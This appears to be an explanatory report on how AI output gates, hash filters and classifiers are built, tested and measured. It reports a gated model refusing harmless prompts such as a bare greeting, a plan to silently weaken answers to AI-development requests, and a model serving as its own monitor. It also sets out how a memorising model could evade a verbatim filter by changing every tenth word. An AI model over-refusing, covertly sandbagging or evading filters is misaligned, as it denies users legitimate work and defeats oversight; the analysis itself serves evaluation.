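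A Bloom filter stores a very large list of runs compactly. It is a row of m bits, all initially 0. To add a run, the program uses k hash functions to convert it into k positions and sets the bits there to 1. To look up a run, the program calculates its positions and reports a match if all those bits are 1. A listed run always matches. An unlisted run can match by accident if other entries have set all its bits, which happens with probability

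p ≈ (1 − e^(−kN/m))^k

where N is the number of stored runs. With 10 bits per run and seven hash functions, p is about 0.8%. With 29 bits and 20 functions, it is about one in a million, and ten billion runs take up about 36 gigabytes.

Like a streaming gate, a matching filter checks each output many times, so it needs a very low error rate per check. A 1,000-word answer contains 991 overlapping ten-word runs. If each lookup has a 0.8% chance of a false match, almost every original answer will trigger at least one. At one in a million per lookup, about one original answer in 1,000 will.

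A Bloom filter can also stop a model from reproducing its training text. Before the model adds a word, the program checks whether that word would complete a listed sequence of words. If it would, the program substitutes another. A false match then changes one word instead of blocking the answer.

Code-duplication filters apply the same idea to programs. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, has an optional setting that blocks suggestions matching public code. A filter that compares the exact text of programs can miss a copy with new variable names. Replacing every name with a placeholder before the comparison solves that problem but causes more false matches, because many programmers write the same short loops and file-handling routines.

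### Matching music

An audio fingerprint has to match even when the recording has been compressed or has background noise. A common method first computes a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is at each moment, and keeps only the strongest peaks. It then pairs nearby peaks and stores each pair's two frequencies and the time between them, along with when the pair occurs in the song.

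Many pairs in an unrelated recording will match something on the list by accident, so the filter also compares their timing. If a clip starts 42 seconds into a listed song, the matching pairs will all occur 42 seconds later in the song than in the clip. Accidental matches will have scattered time differences. The filter reports a copy when enough matching pairs from one song have the same time difference.

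This identifies a particular recording rather than the composition. If a music generator produces a famous melody with a new singer, tempo and arrangement, most of the peaks will be in different places, so the filter will probably miss it even though a listener would recognise the tune.

### New and reworded content

Newly generated content is usually not on any list. Ofcom notes that a filter might match two similar pictures of different hamburgers but should not match two very different pictures of the same one. A generator can likewise produce a forbidden scene from a new angle, and loosening the match threshold enough to catch it would also catch many harmless pictures with similar layouts. Ofcom also found in 2022 that companies could share hash lists for child abuse, terrorism and intimate images, but not for other material such as fraudulent advertisements. An operator whose policy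 covers other material would need to build its own list.

Small changes of wording can defeat verbatim matching. Replacing "best" with "finest" and "worst" with "grimmest" in the sentence about the times leaves no six-word run intact. A filter for five-word runs would still find a match, but only on "of times it was the", which could also appear in an innocent text.

The check during writing has the same weakness. Suppose a model has memorised a passage and the filter prevents it from completing any listed ten-word run. The model writes nine words from the passage, replaces the tenth with a different word, and continues in the same way. The next nine runs all include the replacement word, so none is on the list. The model can therefore reproduce nine words in every ten without a match, including any private facts or distinctive phrases they contain. A count of exact matches would be zero,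 so testers also need to measure approximate copying.

Matching filters are also vulnerable to the deliberate evasion and collision described earlier.

### Mistakes in the list

A wrong entry causes the same error every time someone produces or posts the item. Grimm describes a 2023 case on the chat service Discord involving a harmless-looking picture of a teenager eating popcorn at a computer. The picture came from the start of a video that later became sexual, and Discord had apparently added hashes from the harmless opening as well. Some users tricked others into posting the picture, and Discord automatically closed the accounts of those who posted it. The hash matched the picture correctly, so a stricter distance threshold would not have prevented this.

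Operators often can't inspect the originals, because possessing them is illegal. Apple therefore assumed that its list might contain mistakes or entries added under pressure. It planned to use only hashes that at least two child-safety organisations in separate jurisdictions had supplied independently. This rule would exclude errors made by only one organisation, but also genuine abuse images found by only one. If the organisations copied entries from each other, an error could still pass the check.

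Companies publish little about how often their lists are wrong. Grimm found that in 2023 Meta reversed 3.1% of its removals for child exploitation, while Microsoft reversed 1.1% of its account closures and Pinterest reversed 12.8%. These figures include decisions by classifiers and human moderators, and they count only the mistakes the companies corrected.

### Context and permission

A correct match shows that two items are the same or nearly the same, but it doesn't show why someone copied the item or whether they were allowed to. Grimm cites a study in which Meta examined 150 accounts it had reported to NCMEC and found no malicious intent in more than 75% of them. Some people had shared images to express disgust or as tasteless jokes. Blocking the image can still be right, because the law may forbid the image whatever the intent, but a match alone is weak evidence about the person who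 shared it.

With other material, context can determine whether a copy violates the policy. A historian may need to quote an extremist manifesto, and a programmer may have a licence to use listed code. An operator can record some permissions alongside the list, for example by exempting a publisher's own account. But if a novelist pastes a chapter of her published book into a chatbot and asks for a corrected version, the output will match the listed text almost word for word, and the filter can't determine from the match that she wrote it.

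## Matching and learned detection compared

Comparisons of matching filters and learned classifiers often begin with false-positive rates. Scheffler and Mayer collected typical rates in their survey of moderation under encryption.

| Method | False-positive rate | Time per check | Difficulty of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | about 10⁻³⁸ | 1 ms to 2 s | Easiest to evade |
| Perceptual matching | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻³ | Similar to exact matching | Moderate to hard |
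| Machine learning | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 0.5 to 10 s | Not determined |

By these figures, even a good classifier raises ten times as many false alarms as the worst perceptual hash. But Scheffler and Mayer caution that this may not hold for the best classifiers. Their range for machine learning covers the middle half of the systems they found, many of which filtered spam or malware. Anthropic's cascade had a false-positive rate of at most about 0.05%, which is a twentieth of the lower end of the machine-learning range and within the range for perceptual hashes. The times are also a poor guide, because many of the surveyed systems had to work on encrypted data. A gate that reads its own model's output avoids that delay, and a linear probe adds very little computation.

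### Recall depends on how much is new

A matching filter can have almost no false positives and still miss nearly every violation. If k is the share of violations that copy listed items, then

overall recall = k × (recall on listed items) + (1 − k) × (recall on new items)

Suppose a matching filter catches 95% of copies of known violations but no new violations, and has the false-match rate Apple reported, 3 in 100 million. A classifier catches 80% of both kinds and wrongly flags 0.5% of acceptable items. An image generator and an upload site each handle 1,000,000 items, of which 1,000 are violations, and a miss is 200 times as bad as a wrong block.

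| | Image generator | Upload site |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of listed items | 20 | 900 |
| New violations | 980 | 100 |
| Caught by the filter | 19 | 855 |
| Caught by the classifier | 800 | 800 |
| Wrongly blocked by the filter | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Wrongly blocked by the classifier | 4,995 | 4,995 |
| Total cost with the filter alone | 196,200 | 29,000 |
| Total cost with the classifier alone | 44,995 | 44,995 |

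The filter is cheaper for the upload site but much more expensive for the generator, even though the two false-positive rates are the same in both columns. With these numbers, the filter alone is cheaper only if more than about 82% of violations are copies. Few generators are likely to come near that share, since they mostly produce new material.

Even some upload services are far below it. The European Commission's *implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), which reviews online services' voluntary detection of child sexual abuse material, reports that the social app Yubo suspended 940 accounts in the EU for sharing such material in 2023. Only two of those accounts had shared known images. Yubo could count only what it detected, so the share of known images in the material it missed is unknown.

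The same limit affects a scan UK border officers use to check phones against a police database. The scan does not detect newly made images that are not yet in the database, according to a government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). New images are also becoming more common. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules*.

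### Alteration, upkeep and explanation

The two methods are vulnerable to different changes. Slight cropping can defeat PDQ, but a classifier that recognises the subject will probably still do so after the crop. Pixel changes too small to notice can defeat a classifier, as they did the LAION detector. If a generator's user asks for the same scene from a different angle, a hash of the original will not match the new image, but a classifier has some chance of detecting it.

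When a matching filter misses an altered copy, the operator can add that copy to the list. This works immediately and doesn't change results for unrelated items, although it may not catch the next alteration. Retraining a classifier can fix many similar misses, but it can also introduce errors elsewhere, so the operator has to repeat the tests and reset the threshold. Shenkman and colleagues consider classifiers best suited to objective features, such as clear nudity or blood, for which developers have plenty of varied training data. A matching list needs no training data, but someone has to find and verify every entry.

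Matches are also easier to explain, because the operator can point to the entry that caused the block, whereas a classifier gives a score and perhaps a category. This may not help the user, since the organisations that compile hashes of abuse images keep the hashes secret, partly to prevent evasion. Scheffler and Mayer suggest that a learned detector may call for a milder response or more transparency, because its identification is less certain.

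### What the European error figures measure

The Commission's report covers 2023 and 2024, when EU rules temporarily allowed messaging and email services to scan for abuse material voluntarily. Five companies reported error data, but they calculated it in different ways.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Hash matches that reviewers did not confirm |
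| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flags for new material or grooming on which moderators took no action |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Actions on content that Meta later reversed |
| LinkedIn | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 | Appeals that led to a reversal |
| Microsoft | – | – | Too little data to calculate a rate |

Google's and Yubo's figures are the share of flags that were wrong, or one minus precision, and none of the figures is a false-positive rate. The share of wrong flags is lower for hash matches than for a classifier's flags, as expected, but the services and the kinds of abuse also differ. Google's improvement is uncertain because few matches were unconfirmed in either year, 18 of 1,576 in 2023 and 10 of 1,834 in 2024. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time.

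Meta's figure is a lower bound on its errors. In 2023, users appealed about 254,500 of 3.6 million actions, or 7%, and Meta reversed 11,600. The figure excludes mistakes among the other 93% unless Meta found them itself.

The report also gives a false-positive rate of at most 1 in 50 billion for PhotoDNA, the most widely used hash. If that rate applied to each item scanned, Microsoft's 21.3 billion items over the two years would have produced less than one false match. But Microsoft reported reversing decisions involving 34 items. Some reversals may stem from wrong list entries or from context. The rate might also apply to each comparison with a listed image, in which case a longer list would produce more false matches per item scanned.

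For new material, the Commission cites the child-safety organisation Thorn, whose classifier can reach 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". One doesn't follow from the other without the prevalence π:

false-positive rate = recall × π × (1 − precision) / [precision × (1 − π)]

The two figures are consistent only if at least 9% of the tested items were abuse material. The share in live traffic is far smaller, with Microsoft identifying about 32,000 such items among 11.7 billion in 2023, or 2.7 per million. If new abuse material were equally common, a classifier with a 0.1% false-positive rate would raise about 370 false alarms for each correct flag, even with perfect recall.

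The companies' error figures don't include material that goes undetected, and a classifier can reach even 99% precision by flagging only the most obvious cases. Grimm found that only about half of the organisations he surveyed published meaningful and reasonably accurate figures on child exploitation.

The Commission concluded that the available data were insufficient to settle whether the scanning is proportionate, though it found no sign that the scanning is disproportionate. It has since proposed extending the temporary rules until 2028, according to Digital Watch's *EU moves to extend child abuse detection rules*. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, calls the error rates significant in his critique, *Chat control evaluation report*, and argues against making the rules permanent on such weak evidence. The figures support his complaint about missing data better than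 the one about errors. Google's hash matches were nearly all correct, but Yubo's flags would be hard to act on without human review.

### Testing on images that are illegal to hold

To estimate how often a classifier misses new abuse images, a tester needs a sample of abuse images that the classifier was not trained on. Possessing such images is usually a crime. Grimm notes that US sentencing guidelines recommend 27 to 33 months in prison for a first offender with fewer than ten images, even if none is of the more severe kinds. UK law also covers AI-generated images, so a red-teamer who gets an image generator to produce one has created illegal material.

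One way round this is to send the classifier to an organisation that may lawfully hold the images and have it return only the counts. Australian police played a similar role in the PDQ test described earlier. Another is to test on lawful substitutes, for example by checking whether one detector recognises adult pornography and another recognises children in ordinary photographs. Even if both do well, the tester has no direct evidence of how they perform on the illegal images, where the two features occur together and errors may be more common.

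The UK is setting up a legal route for testing AI models for child abuse material, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Hanson (2025) proposed the changes as amendments to a crime bill in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*. Hanson, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords that the plan would provide a defence for authorised persons who test and investigate such technologies (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

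The bill became law on 29 April 2026, but only certain provisions took effect on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The Act lets a minister make regulations that create the defence, but it does not authorise any company to test. There is no sign of such regulations yet, and no tester is protected until they exist and the minister has authorised that tester.

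The Act also creates an offence of making or possessing a tool designed or adapted to generate abuse images. The official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) marks this offence as not yet in force. The defences to it cover the prevention and investigation of crime, the intelligence agencies and the regulator Ofcom, but none is specific to developers who test their own safeguards.

Demand for classifiers is growing. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that Ofcom finalised rules on 16 November requiring large platforms to detect previously unseen abuse material. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves. This duty covers only content that users share publicly, so it would not by itself require a gate on images that a generator shows privately to one user. According to the Society for Computers & Law's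 *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*, Ofcom may also direct some services to use specific technologies, and it plans to consult on this next year.

The UK's Online Safety Act requires Ofcom to consider how accurate, effective and free from bias such technology is before recommending it in a code of practice, but the Act sets no maximum error rate. A useful standard would require services to report recall separately for listed and unlisted images, because a service could otherwise report excellent results from hash matching alone. Few people can lawfully measure recall on unlisted images, and testing even a claimed miss rate of under 1% would take about 300 of them.

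### Songs and characters

Testers can legally obtain copyrighted music, but the right verdict is harder to define. A song usually has two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording. Under US law, independently imitating the sound of a recording doesn't infringe the copyright in the recording, but a new performance of the same tune can still infringe the copyright in the composition.

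Audio fingerprints identify recordings, so they will probably miss a listed tune in a new performance. A learned similarity detector can cover some of that gap. Developers train a network on pairs of recordings, such as an original and a cover version, so that two performances of one song get similar embeddings and unrelated songs get different ones. The gate flags a generated song x if

cos(e(x), e(r)) > θ for any listed song r

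where e is the network's embedding. The detector still needs a list of protected songs, but it can recognise a listed song in a performance it has never processed before. It can also be wrong in a way that fingerprints rarely are, by responding to a shared genre or chord sequence, neither of which copyright normally protects.

As with perceptual hashes, false matches become more frequent as the list grows. With ten million listed songs and a one-in-a-billion chance of a false match per comparison, an original song would have about a 1% chance of matching at least one of them.

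A fair test of the two methods would use three groups of generated songs. Songs in the first group would reproduce listed recordings, and both methods should flag them. Songs in the second would perform listed tunes in new arrangements, which only the learned detector is likely to catch. Songs in the third would imitate an artist's style without copying any tune, and neither method should flag them. A single accuracy score for all three groups would depend mostly on how many songs the tester put in each.

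Matching can also miss characters in images. A perceptual hash of a film still will match a near copy of that still but not the same character in a new pose. A filter on names in the prompt can fail too, because a user who asks for a video-game plumber in a red cap may get Nintendo's Mario without naming him. A classifier trained on many pictures of Mario could recognise him in the output, but it might also flag other moustached plumbers.

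Recognising a character may not be enough to determine whether an output infringes copyright. The version of Mickey Mouse in the 1928 film *Steamboat Willie* entered the public domain in the United States in 2024, while later versions remain protected. A detector for Mickey Mouse would need to tell them apart, so its test set should include the public-domain version, lookalikes, and the protected character in unfamiliar styles.

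### What Content ID disputes can show

YouTube's Content ID provides the largest public record of copyright matching. Rights holders supply reference files, YouTube compares uploads with them, and a match can lead to a claim that blocks the video or sends its advertising income to the rights holder. Content ID produced about 722 million claims in the first half of 2021, according to YouTube's transparency report. Uploaders disputed about 3.7 million of them, or 0.5%, and won about 60% of those disputes, overturning about 2.2 million claims, or 0.3% of the total.

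The other 99.7% were not necessarily all correct. Some uploaders don't notice a claim or don't think a dispute is worth the trouble, and others fear a penalty if they lose. If even 1% of the undisputed claims were wrong, that would add about 7 million errors, more than three times the number found through disputes.

The 2.2 million aren't all matching errors, either. YouTube releases a claim if the rights holder doesn't respond to the dispute in time. In other cases the match may be correct but the uploader has a licence, or the use is lawful for another reason. Only an independent review of a random sample of claims, disputed and undisputed, would show how many were wrong and why.

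Other services' appeal figures have the same weakness. *Outside Looking In* (Kamara, Knodel and colleagues, 2021) cites figures showing that, in two quarters of 2019, users appealed fewer than 1% of Facebook's 4.8 billion removals and Facebook restored 10.1 million items. So at least a fifth of the appeals succeeded, compared with 4.6% of appeals against Meta's removals of abuse material in 2023. The gap may reflect differences in who appeals and what they appeal against as much as differences in accuracy.

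Content ID's record is also limited as evidence about generators. It covers what people upload, including many straight copies, and does not count the copies the system missed.

### Matching first, then classifying

An operator can use both methods, and all five companies in the Commission's report combine several detection technologies. A typical gate first compares the output with its lists and blocks any match. A classifier then scores the remaining outputs, and the gate blocks those with the highest scores, releases those with the lowest and sends the rest to human reviewers. Matching first saves time, and it also lets the gate block known abuse images without a reviewer having to look at them.

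Human review can remove many wrong blocks, but reviewers make mistakes too. In an example that ignores the matching filter, the gate automatically blocks the 1,000 highest-scoring of the 5,795 outputs that the classifier flagged for the image generator, and 600 of those 1,000 are violations. Reviewers read the other 4,795, of which 200 are violations, and correctly judge 95% of the violations and 95% of the non-violations. At two minutes per output, the review takes about 160 hours.

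Review reduces wrong blocks from 4,995 to 630, but the reviewers also release 10 violations. At a cost ratio of 200, those 10 misses cancel nearly half of the benefit. If reviewers released more than about 11% of the violations they read, the service would be worse off than with no review. An operator with this cost ratio may benefit more from having reviewers spend the same hours on outputs that scored just below the threshold, where they can catch misses.

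To decide whether a layer is worth keeping, the operator needs to know what it adds to the others. Suppose the classifier also catches 80% of the copies that the filter misses. The two layers then produce these results:

| Violations caught, of 1,000 | Image generator | Upload site |
|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 19 | 855 |
| Classifier alone | 800 | 800 |
| Both | 804 | 971 |
| Added by the filter | 4 | 171 |
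| Added by the classifier | 785 | 116 |

The classifier has the same recall on both services, but for each additional violation it catches, it causes about six wrong blocks on the generator and about 43 on the upload site. The filter catches only four additional violations on the generator, but it causes almost no wrong blocks, so it may still be worth running if the operator can get the list cheaply.

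Measuring these contributions requires a verdict from each layer on every output. If the gate stops at the first match, the classifier never scores the matched items, and the operator can't tell how many it would have caught alone. The operator can run both layers on a sample of traffic and record the verdicts before acting on them. Reviewers then label some outputs from each of four groups: those flagged by both layers, by the filter only, by the classifier only and by neither. The operator can then weight each group by its share of traffic to estimate how many violations only one layer catches and how many both miss.

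Listed items come already labelled as violations, but using them as a substitute for this work can overstate recall, because many of them may have been in the classifier's training data. If the classifier catches 95% of listed items and 60% of new ones, a test on the list would give a recall of 95%. For the image generator in the example, the true figure would be about 61%.

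## What deployed gates have shown

A live service receives real users' requests in their natural proportions, but its outputs are unlabeled. Operators learn about errors mainly from flag counts, appeals, complaints and incidents, each of which misses some kinds of error.

### What operators can count

The flag rate is the easiest figure to collect, and companies sometimes quote it as if it were an error rate. In fact it combines correct and incorrect flags:

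flag rate = π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate

where π is prevalence. Suppose a gate flags 0.5% of outputs and 0.1% of outputs are violations. It might catch 95% of the violations and wrongly flag 0.41% of acceptable outputs, or catch 10% and wrongly flag 0.49%. The flag rate is the same in both cases. A falling flag rate is ambiguous too, because users who keep getting flagged may reword their requests or go to another service.

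Appeals and complaints undercount wrong blocks, as the Content ID disputes do. They include almost no misses, since someone who got weapons instructions past a gate has no reason to report it. They are useful mainly because they often identify a specific input that developers can run again.

Incident reports cover only the misses that somebody found. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an unnoticed failure in which about 50,000 contractors, vetted by outside vendors, used Anthropic's models with a software setting meant only for internal use. The setting turned off the classifiers' blocking and logging, so nobody could find the flagged traffic later without going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic eventually had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' messages. Staff then read 62 high-risk conversations that had not come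 from red-teaming and found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help. This result is reassuring only about the conversations Sonnet 5 flagged, since it may have missed others.

An empty log can mean that the traffic is harmless or that the gate is off. To tell the difference, an operator can regularly send a few known violations through every route to the model and check that each one appears in the log.

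### Shadow deployment

In a shadow deployment, the operator runs a gate on live traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. The operator can then test a new classifier or threshold without its errors blocking acceptable outputs, while the existing gate continues to protect the service.

The method is especially useful for comparing two gates. Suppose an operator runs a candidate gate alongside the gate from the earlier example, which catches 950 of the 1,000 violations in a million outputs.

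| | Outputs | Violations | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both | 3,000 | 935 | 2,065 |
| Flagged by the current gate only | 2,945 | 15 | 2,930 |
| Flagged by the candidate only | 500 | 25 | 475 |
| Flagged by neither | 993,555 | 25 | 993,530 |

Before review, the operator knows only the number of outputs in each row. The two gates treat the first and last rows identically, so any difference in the gates' performance must come from the 3,445 outputs on which they disagree. Once reviewers have labelled those outputs, the operator knows that the candidate catches ten more violations and wrongly blocks 2,455 fewer acceptable outputs. Nobody has to search the 993,555 outputs that both gates released.

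A shadow deployment can't show how people will react to the new gate. Attackers have no reason to work around a gate that never blocks them, so its recall may fall once it goes live. Also, if the current gate falls back to a weaker model before the stronger one has answered, the operator would have to generate the stronger model's answer privately for the new gate to check.

### Fable 5's broad launch

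Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with gates that it had deliberately made too broad. They covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8. In its launch announcement, Anthropic warned that most biology and chemistry requests would fall back this way, but put the share of sessions with any fallback at under 5%.

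The 5% is the share of sessions in which the gates flagged at least one request. If sessions averaged 20 requests and each affected session had one flagged request, the rate per request would be 0.25%. The average also doesn't show the large differences between users. If 3% of sessions were about biology and the gates interrupted 90% of them, those sessions would account for 2.7 of the 5 percentage points. A biologist would find the model nearly unusable for work, while most other users would never encounter the gates.

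The effect of a flag also depended on the product. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the developer API blocked a flagged request by default and returned a reason. Developers who wanted a fallback had to opt in to one or build their own. The same false positive could therefore give one user a slightly weaker answer and another user no answer.

Users began complaining almost immediately. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes a bug report about a session in which the user had typed only "hello!". Another user reported being refused help with editing a security architect's résumé, and an immunologist complained that the gate treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after launch,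 although the same question soon got a normal answer. Constantin (2026), in *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, adds that some sessions stopped mid-task, which can disrupt a user's work much more than losing one reply.

These reports show that the gates made obvious errors, but not how often, and they may not identify the cause. The user who typed "hello!" had no files open, but the coding tool's standing instructions were probably part of the input, so the greeting may not have triggered the flag.

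One outside tester tried to measure the false-positive rate. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested Fable 5 on harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of academic exam questions. It used Opus 4.8 as a control to help separate blocks by the new gate from questions that a Claude model would refuse anyway. The tester warns that Anthropic can change the classifier without changing the model, so the results apply only to the day of the test. The results also depend on what counts as an error, because the tester counts every blocked academic question as a false positive, whereas Anthropic blocked most biology on purpose.

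The gates also made it harder to test the model itself. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or Opus 4.8 answered instead. Some evaluators also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic had begun keeping all traffic to the model for 30 days, partly to find false positives.

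Anthropic's evidence about misses came mostly from tests before launch. Participants in a bug bounty on the cybersecurity gate found no universal bypass in more than 1,000 hours. By the rule of three, this is compatible with a rate as high as about one per 330 hours. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a bypass in a short initial test. In another tester's static, non-adaptive test, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message cyber requests, even when they were combined with any of 30 public jailbreak techniques.

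Anthropic later suspended access to Fable 5 and then restored it with a new cybersecurity classifier. According to Anthropic's redeployment announcement, US government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong. Anthropic also acknowledged there that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### The restriction that users could not detect

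A fourth restriction at launch applied to requests for help with developing advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively and without the user knowing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the original wording in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic planned to alter the prompt, shift the model's internal activations or make small changes to its weights. It expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

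That tiny percentage is an average over all traffic, and some organisations could be affected far more. If 0.1% of organisations sent all the affected requests, and each sent an average amount of traffic, the restriction would apply to about 30% of their requests. That overall percentage is also unrelated to the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's cascade for weapons information, which covers different content on different traffic.

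*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI researchers protested against the limits within hours. Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible, with flagged requests falling back to Opus 4.8. It also warned that users might get more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic says an invisible safeguard can have a narrower target and cause very few false positives. This is plausible, because an attacker who learns the result of every attempt can search for wordings just outside the gate's boundary. A wider margin makes that search harder but also blocks more harmless requests.

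However, hiding the gate also hides its errors. A researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the classifier intervened or the model did badly, so false positives would rarely lead to complaints. Outsiders could not have checked the claim of "very few false positives". Determined attackers might still have detected the gate by comparing answers to differently worded versions of the same question. Anthropic concluded that it had made the wrong trade-off.

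### The August revision

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that a new biology classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. Staff had rewritten the policy to describe permitted uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. The changes were meant to let through everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology.

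The 85% drop applies only to biology fallbacks. If biology had caused half of all fallbacks, the total would have fallen by about 43%. The announcement doesn't give the false-positive rate, meaning the share of harmless biology questions that trigger a fallback, before or after the change.

The 85% drop in fallbacks does not establish the new classifier's miss rate either. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, meaning work with both beneficial and dangerous applications. Suppose 1,000 requests used to trigger fallbacks, ten of them were harmful, and the update releases 850. Fallbacks would fall by 85% whether the ten harmful requests were all still flagged or all released.

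Anthropic could narrow this range by having experts review a random sample of the requests that only the old classifier flags, as in the shadow comparison above. If a sample of 300 contained no harmful requests, the rule of three would put the harmful share below about 1%. This would put an upper bound on how much harm the change could have let through at the time of the review, but it would not measure the new gate's total miss rate.

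Professional biologists gained much less than patients and students. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to Opus 5, and Anthropic says the model is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Under Anthropic's policy these blocks are correct, even when the user is developing a vaccine. Anthropic reports on a help page that, as of September 2026, biology is among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. Because correct blocks don't count as false positives, the rate can be low even if the gate blocks a large share of a biologist's legitimate work.

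To discourage coordinated attacks on the gate, Anthropic also bills developers when the classifiers in those categories stop a request before any output appears. It doesn't charge for such early blocks in other categories. Developers can therefore be charged for biology requests that a classifier blocks by mistake.

Anthropic offers some professionals more permissive safeguards after checking their identity. The identity check provides information that no classifier can get from an output alone. A correct protocol for growing a virus may look the same whether a vaccine laboratory or an attacker asked for it.

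### Was the broad launch justified?

Anthropic argues that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone. It also says the model could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable elsewhere, with potentially catastrophic results. Because a miss could do so much harm and the fallback after a false positive does little, weighing the two errors by their harm supports a very low threshold.

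The argument is stronger than you would expect from the number of complaints. A biologist whose questions went to Opus 4.8 lost little, because during a delay Opus 4.8 would have been the best generally available Claude model anyway. Programmers and writers gained a better model. The comparison is less favourable for people whose work stopped halfway through a task, or for developers who had not set up a fallback.

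The argument doesn't justify every false positive, though. Blocking ordinary questions about proteins might be a reasonable safety margin around biology, but blocking a greeting has no safety benefit. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Goldman. The argument also depends on Anthropic narrowing the gates quickly. It did so for everyday biology after about two months, but the replacement cybersecurity classifier was broader than the one before it.

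### Claude as its own monitor

In October 2026, Anthropic described a separate monitor called self-assessment. After Claude answers, the same model receives a hidden instruction to assess the whole conversation, including its own reply. Claude records whether the exchange may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgent it is and whether Claude refused. According to Business Today, the system has run since June and covers a large portion of Claude's traffic. It flags conversations for later investigation but does not block anything.

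The monitor needs little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo reports that each check uses about ten additional tokens and adds less than 2% to computing costs, compared with up to 16% for OpenAI's safeguards.

On Fable 5, the monitor caught 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These rates measure agreement with the other classifier, not recall, which would require knowing which conversations were actually harmful.

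In an invented example with 1,000 harmful conversations, the expensive classifier flags 700 and misses 300. It also wrongly flags 300 harmless conversations, which brings its total to 1,000 flagged. The table shows two monitors that each flag 780 of the conversations the classifier flagged.

| Conversations flagged | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, also flagged by the expensive classifier (700) | 500 | 690 |
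| Harmless, but flagged by the expensive classifier (300) | 280 | 90 |
| Harmful, missed by the expensive classifier (300) | 20 | 250 |
| Agreement with the expensive classifier | 78% | 78% |
| True recall | 52% | 94% |

Anthropic's real monitor may repeat many of the expensive classifier's mistakes, like Monitor A, or mostly avoid them, like Monitor B. To find out, Anthropic would need people to label a sample that includes conversations neither system flagged.

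The monitor's reported false-positive rate is 1%. If 0.1% of conversations were harmful, more than nine in ten of its flags would be wrong. That may be acceptable for ranking cases for later review, but it would be a poor basis for closing accounts automatically.

To test the monitor on unfamiliar threats, Anthropic researchers also removed examples of fraud and cyberattacks from its training data. It still detected 90% of such cases, according to Prothom Alo. This is good evidence that the monitor can detect threats missing from that data. But Claude had presumably read about fraud and hacking during its general training, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitor can detect kinds of misuse that nobody has described.

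In August alone, the monitor found more than 100,000 incidents related to child sexual abuse that involved a single customer. Anthropic reported them to the authorities. This shows that monitoring after the event can catch serious misuse. But the count is weak evidence about recall, because catching one customer's incidents is closer to one success than to 100,000 independent ones.

When Claude both answers requests and judges the answers, a disguised request that gets a harmful answer may also lead Claude to judge that answer harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that the monitor can miss harmful activity, especially when users try to evade it.

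### OpenAI's monitor and human labels

OpenAI has reported a figure closer to true recall, though for older models. Its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini describes a language model that monitors conversations for biological misuse. Red-teamers spent about 1,000 hours trying to get dangerous answers and marked 309 conversations as unsafe. When OpenAI simulated the monitor's blocking on these conversations, the monitor missed four, a recall of 98.7%.

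Because people supplied the labels, this figure doesn't depend on the accuracy of another classifier. With only four misses, the true miss rate on similar conversations could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3.3%. The red-teamers wrote their attacks without the simulated monitor blocking them, so, as OpenAI notes, the test did not cover people who try new strategies after a block. The figure also comes from a test of a monitor intended for deployment, so it doesn't measure how many violations the monitor missed in live traffic.

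### When the missed outputs are public

A gate's misses are hard to count when outputs stay in private chats, but xAI's image generator Grok posted many of its pictures publicly on the social network X. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users had it edit photographs of women, and in some cases children, to remove or replace their clothes.

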